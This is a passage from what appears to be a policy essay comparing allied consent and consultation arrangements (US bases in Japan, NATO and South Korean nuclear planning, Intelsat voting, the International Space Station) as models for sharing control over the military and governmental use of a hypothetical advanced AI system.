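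In a second secret document, a minute from 1960, Fujiyama agreed that if an attack on the United Nations forces in Korea created an emergency, American forces under UN command could immediately launch combat operations from Japan. This removed Japan's right to be asked first in the war most likely to require it. In 1969 Prime Minister Eisaku Sato said publicly that Japan would respond promptly and positively if Washington asked to use the bases to defend South Korea. Japanese officials hoped this statement would replace the secret minute. Washington would then have had to ask before using the bases, though Sato had already indicated that Japan would agree.

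Sato also signed a secret minute with President Richard Nixon in 1969, before the United States returned Okinawa to Japanese rule. Under the minute, the United States would remove its nuclear weapons from the island. If it wanted to bring them back in a grave emergency, it would consult Japan first, and Sato promised to agree without delay.

After a change of government in 2009, Foreign Minister Katsuya Okada ordered an investigation. A panel of scholars led by Shinichi Kitaoka reported in March 2010. It found that the Korean minute was a secret agreement in the strict sense, a written promise that contradicted the public account. It classed the understanding on nuclear-armed ships as a secret agreement in a broader sense. The panel found no proof that the two sides had clearly agreed in 1960 to exempt port visits, but both later knew that they disagreed and chose not to settle the matter.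 It did not consider the Okinawa minute a secret agreement that bound later governments, partly because Sato had kept it privately and had apparently not told his successors.

The panel's account of the ships suggests that American pressure was only part of the explanation. Japanese leaders depended on American protection, but their public strongly opposed nuclear weapons. Avoiding the question suited them as well as Washington, because a formal request would have forced them either to refuse an ally or to accept the weapons openly.

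### Why Britain's vaguer right worked better

Britain's right covered an undefined "emergency" and included a broad escape clause, but British governments came to apply it to any combat mission. The United States asked Britain before attacking Libya, and twice in 2026. Japan's right had three precise triggers, but secret exceptions exempted port visits, forces leaving for war and an emergency in Korea. Those were the situations when Japan was most likely to need it. A government negotiating a veto should therefore examine how the trigger is defined at least as closely as the word "consent".

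The number of requests may understate what Japan gained, since a right to be consulted can also discourage an ally from asking. The United States removed its nuclear weapons from Okinawa before the island came under the 1960 terms. It might have kept them there if stationing them on Japanese soil had required no consultation. But the effect was strongest for weapons kept permanently on land, which are hard to describe as passing through.

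### A say over what runs in a country's data centres

The equivalent right for AI would let a host government refuse consent to specified uses of a foreign system when the computing happens in data centres on its territory. It would not cover the model's release, its use by customers elsewhere, or anything the American government did with a copy in Virginia. It also differs from the European Union's power over its market, which applies to models sold there even if the computers are abroad.

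Suppose Heron's developer has a tenth of its computing capacity near Osaka, and military operations run there need Japan's consent. The American armed forces want Heron to attack a foreign factory network, which would take 2% of the company's capacity. Japan refuses, so the company runs the job in Texas. If its Texas computers are full, it can move an equal amount of ordinary customer work to Osaka. The attack goes ahead, customers are still served, and the company loses almost nothing. It would run short of capacity only if the jobs Japan refused needed more than the 90% it has elsewhere.

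The same thing happens with bombers, but moving them takes longer. When France and Spain refused to let American bombers fly over their territory in 1986, the attack on Libya required many more hours of flying, whereas sending a request to Texas instead of Osaka adds a fraction of a second. Even if Japan seized the machines in Osaka, it could not stop the copies of Heron in Texas.

The host government's consent would matter more when the work is hard to move. A company might need all the chips at one large site to train a new model, or the host's law might require sensitive data to stay in the country. A military unit might need a system close to the fighting because its communications are unreliable. In those cases a refusal could cause real delay, at least until the company built or rented capacity elsewhere.

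The host would also have to know what the computers were doing. Campaigners can photograph a B-1 bomber at Fairford, but they cannot tell from outside a data centre whether Heron is repairing a factory's software or attacking it. Japan would need access to usage records and technical staff able to check them. Otherwise, it would depend on the company's description of each job.

The wording of the trigger would matter as much as it did in 1960. If the agreement covered only "military operations launched from Japan", Heron could plan an attack in Osaka and send the final command from Texas. If it covered only "major" new models, the company could describe a much more capable version as an update. Japan could close these gaps by including planning work, defining major changes by tested capabilities, and requiring the company to report regularly even when it thought it did not need consent. But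 Washington could still move the whole operation to Texas, and a partner would keep its say there only if its right did not depend on territory.

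## Nuclear consultation in NATO and South Korea

NATO's non-nuclear members have a right to be consulted about the use of American nuclear weapons, wherever the weapons are, but only if there is time. The allies have therefore put most of their effort into shaping the plans and rules that a US president would already have when a crisis began. South Korea gained a similar role in 2023. In both alliances, the president alone decides whether to use American nuclear weapons.

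### What the allies complained about

In January 1954 John Foster Dulles, the American secretary of state, said that the United States would depend on its capacity to retaliate instantly, at places "of our own choosing". Lester Pearson, Canada's foreign minister, could not tell whether "our" included the allies, and suggested the slogan "No annihilation without consultation". *No Annihilation Without Representation* (Michaels, 2022) takes its title from a later version of the slogan and examines how NATO's members argued over decisions to use nuclear weapons.

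The allies feared that the United States might start a nuclear war in Europe without asking them, but also that it might refuse to use nuclear weapons when they needed it to. The second fear grew after the Soviet Union launched Sputnik in 1957, because Soviet missiles would soon be able to reach American cities.

A veto would have eased the first fear but worsened the second. If all 15 members had to agree, an attacker could have blocked a nuclear response by frightening just one of them. West German officials wanted a say because their country would be the main battlefield, but they also wanted a quick decision and accepted that several fingers on the "safety catch" would weaken deterrence. Some Danish officials preferred to have no say, because voters who knew Denmark could influence the decision would press it to refuse.

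It was also unclear who could authorise the use of nuclear weapons. In 1960 General Adolf Heusinger, West Germany's most senior soldier, believed that NATO's supreme commander in Europe, who is always an American, needed the unanimous approval of the North Atlantic Council, where every member has a seat. Others believed that American commanders had standing permission to use nuclear weapons if attacked.

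In April 1954 Dulles told the Council that some emergencies would leave no time to consult, so the allies should agree in advance, as far as they could, on what to do in various circumstances. By October 1961 NATO was working on a catalogue of plans from which political leaders could choose a suitable action, according to a declassified paper, NATO (1961). Using nuclear weapons would still require a specific political decision.

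### The Athens guidelines

Early in 1962 Dirk Stikker, NATO's secretary general, proposed that members make the decision by weighted vote, or leave it to a small group of states. The United States rejected both ideas. At Athens in May, ministers instead agreed on guidelines that made consultation depend on the kind of attack:

- After a Soviet nuclear attack, the chances to consult would be "extremely limited".
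- After a large conventional attack, the allies "anticipated" consultation.
- After a smaller or more ambiguous attack that conventional forces could not hold, any decision to use nuclear weapons would be "subject to prior consultation" in the Council.

The promise was therefore firmest in crises that developed slowly. Washington also agreed to consult the Council, again if time permitted, about using nuclear weapons anywhere in the world. This addressed a worry Britain and Canada had held since the Korean War.

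The allies wanted a secure supply of nuclear weapons as well as a say in decisions about them. The Press' *Nuclear Arms* (1962), a newspaper report from the month before the Athens meeting, reported that the Europeans hoped for guarantees that the United States would not unilaterally reduce the weapons committed to NATO. The Athens communiqué, reproduced in NATO's archival collection *Nuclear Planning Group*, confirmed that the United States would keep providing the weapons NATO's defence required. Ministers also set up procedures for all members to exchange information about the role of those weapons.

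They did not settle how the Council would reach a decision. In July 1962 General Maxwell Taylor, a military adviser to President Kennedy, told him that nobody had officially defined the procedure. Taylor also distinguished releasing weapons to the supreme commander from deciding to use them, and it was uncertain whether the first implied the second. General Lauris Norstad, the supreme commander, thought that the Council would decide once the president had released the weapons, but he later hinted that he would have spoken to the most important governments one by one. At a 1966 exercise, someone asked Norstad's successor, Lyman Lemnitzer, what he did with requests to use nuclear weapons. Lemnitzer replied that he put them on the secretary general's desk.

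The Cuban missile crisis came five months after Athens, and Michaels describes NATO consultation as notably absent from it. Kennedy did not break the Athens promise, since he never decided to use nuclear weapons. But the allies would have shared the consequences of a war, and by the time a president was considering nuclear use, he might already have made the decisions that mattered most to them.

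### The Multilateral Force

Some American officials wanted the allies to share ownership of nuclear weapons. Time's *NATO*, a report from the Athens meeting, called a long-standing scheme for a NATO nuclear force virtually dead, but the idea returned in 1963 as the Multilateral Force. Participating allies would jointly own 25 ships carrying 200 American Polaris missiles, each ship with a crew from several countries. West Germany, which had promised not to make nuclear weapons, would share ownership of some without having its own arsenal.

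The planners could not find a voting rule that suited both sides. If firing required unanimity, the Europeans would pay for missiles that the United States could still refuse to launch, which was already their complaint. If a majority could fire, the other members might take the United States into a nuclear war against its will.

In February 1963, the American strategist Klaus Knorr proposed that all 15 members decide by consensus in peacetime and that five of them decide by majority in wartime. Three non-nuclear states could then have outvoted the United States and Britain, which supplied the weapons. Norstad, by then retired, suggested a majority vote among the United States, Britain, France, West Germany and perhaps two rotating members. A country that lost the vote could withhold its nuclear forces, except those it had already committed to NATO. The United States would have kept control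 of most of its arsenal, but it could still have lost control of the weapons it had committed.

Britain and France also had their own bombs and little reason to pay for shared ones. The Soviet Union objected to any West German access to nuclear weapons, which made the force an obstacle to the non-proliferation treaty that Washington wanted. Congress would also have had to change American law. President Johnson stopped pressing for the force at the end of 1964, and the allies turned to sharing nuclear plans instead of weapons.

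An ally that bought votes in a jointly owned AI project would face the same difficulty.

### The Nuclear Planning Group

In May 1965 Robert McNamara, the American defense secretary, proposed that a committee of defense ministers study how the allies could take a larger part in nuclear policy. Ten countries joined it and divided the work among groups on communications, data exchange and nuclear planning. Ministers from the United States, Britain, West Germany, Italy and Turkey met four times in 1966 to discuss nuclear planning. That December NATO made the arrangement permanent by creating the Nuclear Planning Group, which first met in Washington on 6 and 7 April 1967.

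At first, only seven countries sat in NATO's Nuclear Planning Group at a time. The United States, Britain, Italy and West Germany had permanent seats, and other allies took turns in the remaining three. According to NATO's *Nuclear Planning Group (NPG)*, rotation ended in 1979, and every ally now belongs except France, which chose not to take part. Defence ministers usually represent their countries. Between ministers' meetings, a Staff Group drawn from the national delegations in Brussels does the detailed work. The United States chairs a High Level Group of senior officials from the capitals, which advises on policy, planning and forces.

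The planning group decides by consensus, so one ally can block a common policy. This gives small states more formal power over NATO's guidelines than over a launch. The United States still has the advantage of owning most of the weapons and knowing the most about them.

The group reduced that advantage by giving allied ministers new information. In January 1969 Secretary of State William Rogers sent President Nixon a review of the group's first years, *The State of European Thinking about the NATO Tactical Nuclear Weapons Issue* (Rogers, 1969). None of the group's studies had shown how NATO could use more than a small fraction of its shorter-range weapons in Europe without destroying most of the continent. The ministers had also concluded that using nuclear weapons first was not necessarily in NATO's interest, but they wanted to keep the option.

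One of the studies concerned atomic demolition munitions, small nuclear charges for blocking mountain passes and other routes. Some allies wanted commanders to have advance permission to use them, since the charges would be most useful in the first hours of an invasion. The United States refused. West Germany lost much of its interest after its officials examined how much damage the weapons would do in Germany. Better information therefore changed what an ally asked for, as well as helping it argue with the Americans.

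### The guidelines of 1969 and 1986

In October 1968 the group asked Britain and West Germany to draft political guidelines for NATO's first use of nuclear weapons. The Americans asked the drafters to keep in touch but did not write the first version. Rogers expected any American objections to be largely about degree and emphasis.

The drafters had to state the purpose of a first nuclear strike. According to *Basics of a New Nuclear Strategy for NATO* (Kamp, 2025), most of the American military wanted to use nuclear weapons to change the course of a battle, while most Europeans wanted to use a few of them to convince the attacker that continuing was too dangerous. Fighting a battle with nuclear weapons could require a great many explosions, mostly on European soil. In November 1969 NATO adopted the Provisional Political Guidelines, which treated first use mainly as a signal of resolve.

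That left open what to do if the attacker ignored the signal. A second round of strikes might persuade it to stop, or might lead to a general nuclear war. The allies took until 1986 to agree on the General Political Guidelines, which also covered later strikes. Kamp finds that these guidelines, too, primarily reflected the European preference for a political signal.

The allies also gained a say on targets. The United States preferred targets in Eastern Europe and on NATO territory, because striking the Soviet Union would invite retaliation against American cities. The Europeans wanted Soviet targets because they feared that the two superpowers would otherwise fight a nuclear war in Europe and escape most of the damage. The United States gradually compromised and agreed to discuss possible targets regularly with every ally except France.

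### How a request would reach the president

The allies had less success with the procedure for actually deciding to use nuclear weapons. In 1960 Norway asked for a veto over nuclear strikes on targets in its territory, and Norstad offered only to obtain prior approval "to the maximum practicable extent". In 1968 the members agreed to give "special weight" to the views of the countries most directly involved, meaning those where the weapons would be used or launched and those providing the warheads or the means of delivery. The United States was one of these countries, so the formula did not give a German objection priority over an American wish to use the weapons.

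That summer Manlio Brosio, the secretary general, sent members a questionnaire about who would decide and how. The United States chose not to answer. British and Canadian representatives suggested letting the Council veto nuclear use after the president had released the weapons, but the Americans objected that an enemy could then paralyse NATO by cutting one line of communication. The following year Melvin Laird, the US defence secretary, told Brosio that detailed procedures might tempt the Soviet Union to test whether the alliance could act.

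By the early 1980s the route was roughly as follows, in accounts by the supreme commander and the British government that Michaels quotes:

1. A NATO commander who expects conventional defence to fail sends the allies an early notification and then a warning, so that they can start thinking about the decision.
2. The commander sends the request itself to NATO headquarters, to all member governments and to the two nuclear powers, the United States and Britain.
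3. The governments give their views, which NATO passes to the nuclear powers if there is time.
4. The president, or the prime minister if the weapons are British, decides and informs the commander and the allies.

A member government could also start the process by asking for nuclear use. A 1985 report to the US Senate noted that the condition about time and circumstances made consultation optional. In 1969, American officials privately thought that they did not have to consult NATO even about a formal request from the supreme commander until Washington had tentatively decided to grant it.

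NATO does not publish its current procedures in detail, but the basic order is probably similar. NATO says the Nuclear Planning Group is now the forum for consultation in a crisis or war as well as in peacetime. The United States keeps nuclear bombs in Belgium, Germany, Italy, the Netherlands, Turkey and, once again, Britain, and some allied pilots train to carry them. NATO said in 2022 that such a mission would need the group's explicit political approval and authorisation from the American president and the British prime minister. Because the group works by consensus, one ally could in principle hold up a mission by allied aircraft, and any government could refuse to send its own pilots.

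The president could avoid both obstacles by using an American submarine or bomber. But the allies cannot use the bombs on their bases without the United States, which keeps "absolute control and custody" of them and fits them with locks.

Exercises showed that the process might work badly under pressure. In a 1975 exercise, warnings and requests took so long to reach the capitals that American officials were concerned. Two years later, an American assessment found that players tended to skip the complicated steps of taking 15 countries to war. Politicians seldom took part, and officers often played their roles.

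At a 1968 exercise, staff officers worked on making the military situation sound desperate enough for leaders to approve their requests. In a real war, the allied governments, and perhaps the president too, would have depended heavily on the commander's description of the battle, like the uninformed principal in Aghion and Tirole's model.

### Influence or reassurance

Kamp believes the allies gained real influence. By the mid-1980s they had helped write the rules on when and why NATO would use nuclear weapons, and were discussing targets with the Americans. The strongest evidence is the 1969 guidelines, which two European governments drafted and which were closer to the European view than to the view of most of the American military.

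Michaels gives reasons to think much of this was reassurance. He finds that NATO deliberately kept the decision process vague, because a precise one would have exposed disagreements between its members. In 1974 Donald Rumsfeld, then the American ambassador to NATO, told his colleagues that consultation did "not have as an objective the development of a collective view". Michaels judges that NATO protected its unity in peacetime at the risk of chaos in a war. Kamp thinks the allies settled the consultation procedures in 1986, but Michaels' evidence stops shortly before then because most later records are still secret.

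Both accounts can be right, since Kamp's best evidence is about plans and Michaels' is about the moment of decision. A president with a few minutes to decide would probably choose from options that planners had already prepared. If the allies had got a small strike added to the list or a German target removed, they would have influenced the decision without taking part in it. But the president could ignore the guidelines, and NATO has never had to use them.

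The United States also won important arguments in these years. It wanted NATO to fight longer with conventional forces before using nuclear weapons. The allies formally accepted that strategy in 1967, although many feared that delaying nuclear use would weaken deterrence. The Europeans then had their greatest influence over what the first nuclear strikes should achieve. Some Americans may have come to prefer limited strikes anyway, since Washington also worried about escalation.

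Allied influence was weaker outside the agreed subjects. In 1973 the United States and the Soviet Union promised to consult each other urgently whenever they faced a risk of nuclear war. Washington had shown Britain the text beforehand but had not consulted all its allies. Some of them took the agreement to mean that Moscow would now come before them. American officials assured them that the Athens guidelines still applied.

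This kind of influence can also lapse. After the Cold War, NATO ended its standing nuclear plans, and Kamp argues that it no longer has an agreed nuclear strategy. When fears grew in autumn 2022 that Russia might use a nuclear weapon in Ukraine, the United States issued warnings, but Kamp finds that NATO as a whole did not seriously consider its response. NATO says it updated its nuclear policy in 2024, but the policy may not contain rules about when and why to use the weapons, and outsiders cannot check.

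The allies have since shown more interest in planning. On 18 June 2026 the Nuclear Planning Group's ministers agreed to strengthen NATO's nuclear planning capacity, according to NATO (2026). LRT's *NATO breaks 19-year silence on nuclear deterrence as allies pledge modernisation* (2026) reported that their statement was the group's first public one in 19 years.

### South Korea's bargain

The United States has long offered allies nuclear protection if they agree not to build their own weapons. South Korea strained that bargain in early 2023, when President Yoon Suk-yeol spoke publicly about his country's capacity to build a bomb. South Korean conservatives had argued for building one for over a decade, but Yoon brought the argument to the presidential level, according to *Friendly Proliferation*, a 2026 report from the Washington think tank CSIS. The main reason was North Korea's growing arsenal,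 though doubts about American protection also contributed.

On 26 April 2023 Yoon and President Joe Biden issued the Washington Declaration. Yoon reaffirmed South Korea's commitment to the Non-Proliferation Treaty, which forbids it to build nuclear weapons. Biden promised to "make every effort to consult" Seoul about any possible nuclear use on the Korean peninsula. The two presidents also set up the Nuclear Consultative Group, in which their officials would discuss nuclear planning and how South Korea's conventional forces could support American nuclear operations.

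South Korea repeated the promise not to build nuclear weapons that it had made by ratifying the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1975. The promise still mattered to Washington, because South Korea has the industry and expertise to build a bomb and the treaty allows a member to leave on three months' notice. In return, Seoul gained more insight into American planning for a war with North Korea, but no veto. Biden promised only to make an effort to consult Seoul, which left a future president free to decide that there was no time.

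Seoul kept its bargaining power after the deal, unlike Britain in 1948, which gave up most of its spare uranium along with its veto. Washington still has a reason to keep the South Koreans satisfied, since it would lose much of its influence over them if they built a bomb. CSIS finds that the debate in Seoul has cooled since the declaration but continues. A country that closed its advanced AI programme in exchange for a planning role might lose its bargaining power much sooner, as its engineers left and its computers went out of date.

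In July 2024 Biden and Yoon approved joint guidelines on nuclear deterrence and operations, which set out principles and procedures for the two countries' officials and armed forces. The text is secret, so outsiders cannot tell how far it limits American choices. South Korean officials said the United States would now assign nuclear forces to missions on the peninsula in peacetime as well as in war. The guidelines came 15 months after the declaration, whereas NATO took seven years after Athens to agree on its first guidelines on use. Two governments can agree faster than NATO's 15 members could, and they had NATO's experience to draw on.

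South Korea's group is narrower than NATO's. The United States withdrew its nuclear weapons from the country in 1991, so South Korea has no American bombs to carry and cannot block a mission by grounding its pilots. Officials lead the talks, whereas NATO's group usually brings together defence ministers.

### The group after Biden and Yoon

Both founders had left office by April 2025, but the group continued under Trump and South Korea's new president, Lee Jae-myung. It survived the change of leaders better than Roosevelt's private promises to Churchill did, probably because the declaration was public and officials in both countries had regular work to do under it.

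The joint statement from the group's 2025 session, held under the new governments, was the first to leave out North Korea and its disarmament, according to ABC Color's *Seúl y Washington reincorporan la desnuclearización norcoreana a un informe nuclear clave* (2026). When the group met again in Seoul on 11 June 2026, the two governments restored the goal of a North Korea without nuclear weapons. They also reviewed their work on information sharing, crisis procedures, joint exercises and public messages, according to Reuters' *US, South Korea hold nuclear deterrence talks* (2026). South Korea's defence ministry has announced a seventh meeting for 7 and 8 December 2026 in Washington, according to The Korea Herald's *S. Korea, US to hold strategic talks on N.K. nuclear deterrence* (2026).

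Seoul is also asking to take over wartime command of its forces, which would currently fall to an American general. Reuters notes that this raises questions about how the allies would coordinate conventional operations with nuclear planning. A South Korean commander would need to know where and when the United States might launch a nuclear strike, at least to keep his own troops clear of it. The transfer could therefore strengthen Seoul's claim to information about American nuclear plans, though not its claim to a share in the decision to strike.

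South Korea also wants more nuclear technology. In September 2026 its vice foreign minister discussed plans for nuclear-powered submarines and changes to the civil nuclear agreement with the United States, according to The Korea Times' *Vice FM meets US Stimson Center delegation to discuss alliance* (2026). Neither would break South Korea's promise not to build a bomb. But if the new agreement gave South Korea more freedom to enrich uranium, it would need less time to build one, so Washington might offer more to keep the promise in force.

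### Agreeing the rules beforehand

NATO and South Korea both accepted that an ally might not have time to give its views once a nuclear crisis began. Their officials therefore try to influence the US president's decision months or years earlier, when they can study the likely damage, argue about targets and add or remove options. The president gives up no legal authority by listening to them, but an ally can gain some real authority because leaders in a hurry rely on what their staff have already prepared.

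Washington and Tokyo could do the same for Heron's military use. They might agree in peacetime that Heron would not attack hospitals or civilian power grids, that its first targets in a conflict would be the systems an attacker was using, and that Japan would get an hour's warning before any operation through its networks. American officers would then prepare operations within those limits for the president to choose from in an emergency. These rules would still apply if the work moved to Texas, unlike a right based on data centres in Osaka.

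The rules would need frequent revision. NATO's members took 17 years to extend their guidelines on the first nuclear strike to cover what came after it, while Heron's developer might release a much more capable model within months. Washington alone would decide on any use that the two governments had not foreseen.

Allies could check whether the United States was following agreed rules more easily with AI than with nuclear weapons, which no country has used in war since 1945. American forces might use Heron every week. If Washington let Japanese officials see the records, they could soon tell whether it was following the rules, and could ask for better rules if it was not.

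## Intelsat and the International Space Station

America's allies discussed its nuclear plans but owned none of the weapons. In two civilian space projects, other countries owned part of the system, and public agreements set out how they would share decisions with the United States. Intelsat, which ran the first global network of communications satellites, gave its members votes in proportion to their investment. The five partners in the International Space Station try to agree on everything, but NASA, the American space agency, can decide many questions if they do not agree in time.

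### Why the United States wanted partners

The United States could have started a satellite communications system alone in the early 1960s because it was ahead in the technology and controlled the rockets. Comsat, the company it created for the purpose, raised $200 million from investors and ordered its first satellite before any other government signed up. European governments considered threatening to build a rival system but decided they lacked the technology, according to *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025), a study by the research group Forethought.

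The US government chose an international satellite system without consulting its future partners. It was losing the space race, and two days after Yuri Gagarin's flight in April 1961, President Kennedy asked aides how to win it. They suggested a global satellite network as well as a Moon landing. Officials also wanted to reach developing countries before the Soviet Union did. The likely alternative was a private network run by AT&T, the dominant American telephone company. Its satellites needed expensive ground stations and would mainly have served rich countries.

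A purely American system would have been poor propaganda. It would also have needed foreign help, because other countries had to allow ground stations on their territory and agree to reserve radio frequencies. The frequencies were decided in a body where each country had one vote.

The Americans kept the talks small and outside the United Nations, where the Soviet Union might cause delays and developing countries would probably want equal votes. The Europeans negotiated as a bloc, so the Americans insisted on including Canada, Japan and Australia as a counterweight. Governments began signing an interim agreement in August 1964, two years after Congress passed the law behind the project. Intelsat launched its first satellite in 1965 and reached global coverage in 1969, in time to broadcast the Moon landing.

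### Which coalitions could pass or block a decision

Each member's votes equaled its quota, the percentage of the system that it paid for and owned. The negotiators based the quotas on expected use, which they estimated from international telephone traffic. They also counted long-distance domestic calls, such as those to Hawaii and Puerto Rico, which raised the American share.

The annex to the *Agreement establishing Interim Arrangements for a Global Commercial Communications Satellite System* (UK Treaty Series, 1966) gave the United States 61 votes out of 100. Forethought puts the American share at 60.1%, but the annex's figures add up to 100 only with 61. Britain had 8.4 votes, France and West Germany 6.1 each, Canada 3.75, Australia 2.75, Italy 2.2, and Japan and Switzerland 2 each. Ten smaller European members shared the rest, bringing the European total to 30.5.

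The governing committee had to try to act unanimously. If it failed, a simple majority of the votes cast was enough for ordinary decisions, so the United States could pass them alone. Fourteen kinds of decision needed more support, including those on the type of satellite, budgets, large contracts, launches and the price of using the system. For these, the supporters' combined votes had to exceed the largest member's votes by at least 12.5. For some, the margin fell to 8.5 if the committee had not decided within 60 days.

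| Decision | Votes needed | Who could pass it | Which partners could block it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | More than half of those cast | The United States alone | None by voting |
| Important | 73.5 | The United States and partners with 12.5 votes | Partners with more than 26.5 votes |
| Some important decisions after 60 days | 69.5 | The United States and partners with 8.5 votes | Partners with more than 30.5 votes |

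The partners had only 39 votes between them, so they could never force a decision on the United States. But Washington needed 12.5 of those votes for every important decision. Canada, Australia and Japan could supply 8.5, and the other 4 had to come from Europe, where Britain, France or West Germany could each provide enough alone. Without the three non-European partners, France and West Germany together fell just short, with 12.2 votes.

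A united Europe could therefore block an important decision, but it needed all three of its largest members to do so. Without France, for example, the Europeans had 24.4 votes, and they needed more than 26.5.

The 60-day rule weakened even a united Europe. Canada, Australia and Japan together had exactly the 8.5 votes the lower margin required, so with their support the United States could overrule every European government after two months. If any one of the three refused, the United States again needed European votes. Britain's 8.4 votes alone would not have been enough. The lower margin applied only to choosing the satellites for global coverage, and to budgets, contracts and launches for the initial system. On other matters, such as the price of using the satellites, a European veto did not expire.

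The committee also could meet only if members with a combined 69.5 votes were present. If every European representative had walked out, the United States, Canada, Australia and Japan could still have continued the meeting.

New members would reduce everyone's share, so the agreement capped the newcomers' combined quotas at 17%. At that limit, the American share would fall from 61% to about 50.6%, still a majority. But Europe could lose its veto. Once non-European newcomers held about 4.4% of the votes, they could join the United States, Canada, Australia and Japan to reach the 12.5-point margin without European support. The Europeans had some protection, because setting the financial terms for countries joining later also counted as an important decision.

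In practice the committee made most of its decisions unanimously, according to Forethought. The voting record alone cannot show whether Washington changed its proposals to win support or the partners accepted them because they had no other system to join.

### Comsat's two roles

Comsat cast the American votes and managed the system. It was a private company, formed in February 1963 to carry out the 1962 law (COMSAT, 1978). Telecommunications companies held half its shares and the public held the rest. The president appointed three of its fifteen directors.

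As manager, Comsat drafted the budgets, recommended the type of satellite, ran the system and chose most of the contractors. The committee had to approve contracts above $500,000, but it relied on Comsat's evaluation of the bids. In Aghion and Tirole's terms, Comsat had more real authority than its 61 votes alone would have given it, because it knew the most about the choices.

The partners had some ways to check Comsat's work. Comsat had to give any committee member the information they needed to do their job. Members could also nominate technicians to help assess satellite designs, although Comsat had to agree to the committee's selection. A similar rule for Heron would let Japanese engineers help test the model before their government voted on its release.

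Partners also received satellite service, a return on their investment and free use of inventions made under Intelsat's contracts. Their companies could expect work roughly in proportion to their quotas, but only if their bids matched others on quality, price and delivery.

### The promise to renegotiate

The Europeans accepted these terms partly because they were temporary. The committee had to recommend permanent arrangements by 1 January 1969, and the United States then had three months to call a conference. Everyone expected the American technological lead to shrink, which would give Europe a stronger position in the second negotiation.

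Washington was willing to give up later influence because it cared most about the first decisions, especially the choice of satellite. It wanted, and got, satellites in geostationary orbit, which stay above one point on the equator and can serve simple ground stations over a wide area. The interim terms also stayed in force until a permanent agreement replaced them, so a slow negotiation favoured the United States. The governments had aimed to finish by January 1970, but the new agreement took effect only in February 1973, after a compromise proposal from Japan and Australia.

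The 1973 terms capped the American vote at 40%, however much the United States used the system, so it could no longer win even a simple majority alone. Management moved from Comsat to Intelsat itself, in a transition that lasted until 1979. Members also gained a procedure for setting up separate satellite systems, which the United States had wanted to keep forbidden. Each country had one vote in a new assembly, but a board with votes based on members' shares still ran daily business.

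Intelsat did its original job and kept a near-monopoly on international satellite communications for more than a decade. Then it faced competition from national and regional satellite systems, and in the 1990s from fibre-optic cables. Competition forced it to cut prices in rich countries. Because its rules forbade charging different prices in different places, it had to cut them in poor countries too, where it could otherwise have charged much more. The end of the Cold War also removed much of America's reason for supporting it. With little support left among the developed countries, Intelsat became a private company in 2001.

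The United States kept its side of the bargain by accepting a smaller vote. This is better evidence that a leading government will keep a promise than Roosevelt's private assurances to Churchill, but the promise was easier to keep because Washington already had the satellites it wanted and its partners' technology was improving.

### NASA's lead on the space station

In 1984 President Reagan told NASA to build a space station and invited allies to join. Canada, Japan and European countries signed a first agreement in 1988, and Russia joined later. A new agreement, signed in January 1998, covers fifteen governments but only five partners, because the Europeans act as one partner through the European Space Agency (ESA). The Government of Canada's *Civil International Space Station Agreement Implementation Act* (1999) reproduces the text.

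The partner governments describe the International Space Station as a "genuine partnership" under the "lead role" of the United States. NASA manages the programme as a whole, sets the overall safety requirements and coordinates operations. The other agencies manage their own programmes and the parts they supply.

NASA and ESA's *Memorandum of Understanding* (1998) makes a Multilateral Coordination Board, with a representative of each partner and an American chair, responsible for overseeing the station's operation and use. The board should decide by consensus, but the chair may decide if the members cannot agree "within the time required". Because the board does not count votes, Europe cannot be outvoted, but NASA can overrule it.

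ASK Magazine (2013), a NASA publication, justifies this power by pointing out that someone has to make timely decisions, especially in an emergency, and that NASA contributes the most. The partners prepare emergency procedures in advance and consult each other if an unexpected problem arises. If they run out of time, NASA makes the decisions needed to protect the station and its crew, in a way the partners have already agreed on.

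### Limits on the chair's power

The chair can settle only technical questions and those about running the programme. If a disagreement is mainly about something else, including politics, the partners must negotiate, first through officials and then through the heads of their agencies. They can finally take the matter to their governments. Arbitration is possible only if the governments concerned agree. NASA therefore has no final word on political disputes, although the rule does not define what makes a dispute political.

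A partner can also challenge one of the chair's technical decisions through the same consultations. While the consultations continue, the partner does not have to carry out the decision on its own parts of the station. The chair cannot take away any right that the memorandum specifically gives a partner.

A separate board, also with an American chair, controls the station's design. ESA can appeal the board's decisions to a committee that NASA and ESA chair together. During an appeal, ESA can leave its own equipment unchanged while NASA goes ahead with changes to American equipment. For example, if NASA wanted a new connection between an American and a European module, it could start changing the American side, but the connection would be useless until ESA changed the European side.

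These rights depend on ownership. Each partner owns the parts it provides, keeps legal control over them, and judges whether a proposed use of them is for "peaceful purposes". This gives Europe a say over some American activity, because NASA has the right to 46.7% of the research space in the European laboratory. If NASA proposed an experiment there that ESA considered military, ESA could refuse it.

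But ESA could not stop NASA from doing the same experiment in an American laboratory. It also cannot use its judgment about peaceful purposes to deny a partner shared resources such as electricity. Each partner has a broader veto over outsiders, since all five must agree before a country or company outside the partnership can use a laboratory.

Any addition to the station needs the United States' agreement, even if another partner pays for it. The United States also needed Canada's robotic arm and related equipment to assemble and maintain the station, so the partners agreed that if Canada withdraws, it must ensure that the United States can keep using that equipment, and the two governments must negotiate compensation. A country that supplied an essential part of an AI project might have to accept a similar clause, which would weaken its threat to leave.

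### The first space tourist

Russia tested these rules in 2001 by selling a seat to Dennis Tito, a Californian businessman, for $20 million. Tito had paid to visit Mir, Russia's own station, but Russia decided to scrap it. NASA argued that April was too soon for an amateur to visit, because the crew would still be assembling the new station. NASA proposed October instead, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *Space squabble*. In March NASA refused to let Tito train at its centre in Houston, so the Russian crew boycotted their first day of training there.

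Europe, Canada and Japan shared NASA's concerns about safety. Tito had not completed the training described in the partners' draft guidelines, and nobody had settled the legal arrangements. On 20 April, eight days before the launch, Russia formally asked the board for an exemption. The board approved it unanimously on 24 April, according to ESA's *International Space Station partners grant flight exemption for Dennis Tito* (2001).

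The partners obtained several conditions. Tito would have extra safety training and limited access to the parts of the station that Russia had not supplied. A member of the station's crew would escort him in the American laboratory and connecting module. No partner would propose another amateur until they had all adopted rules for choosing and training such visitors. NASA postponed major maintenance and tests of the new robotic arm until Tito had left, and it did not charge Russia for the disruption.

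ESA presented the outcome as proof that the partnership's procedures worked. Brown (2001), in *NASA loses bid to stop joyride flight of Dennis Tito*, described the American-led board as "faced with no options". Michael Hawes, the NASA official who chaired the board, called the agreement a good solution "given all the realities". During the flight, a former cosmonaut who directed Russia's part of the programme told reporters more bluntly that NASA had not wanted Tito to go, "but he did" (Los Angeles Times, *Tito Wins Praise From Russian Crew*).

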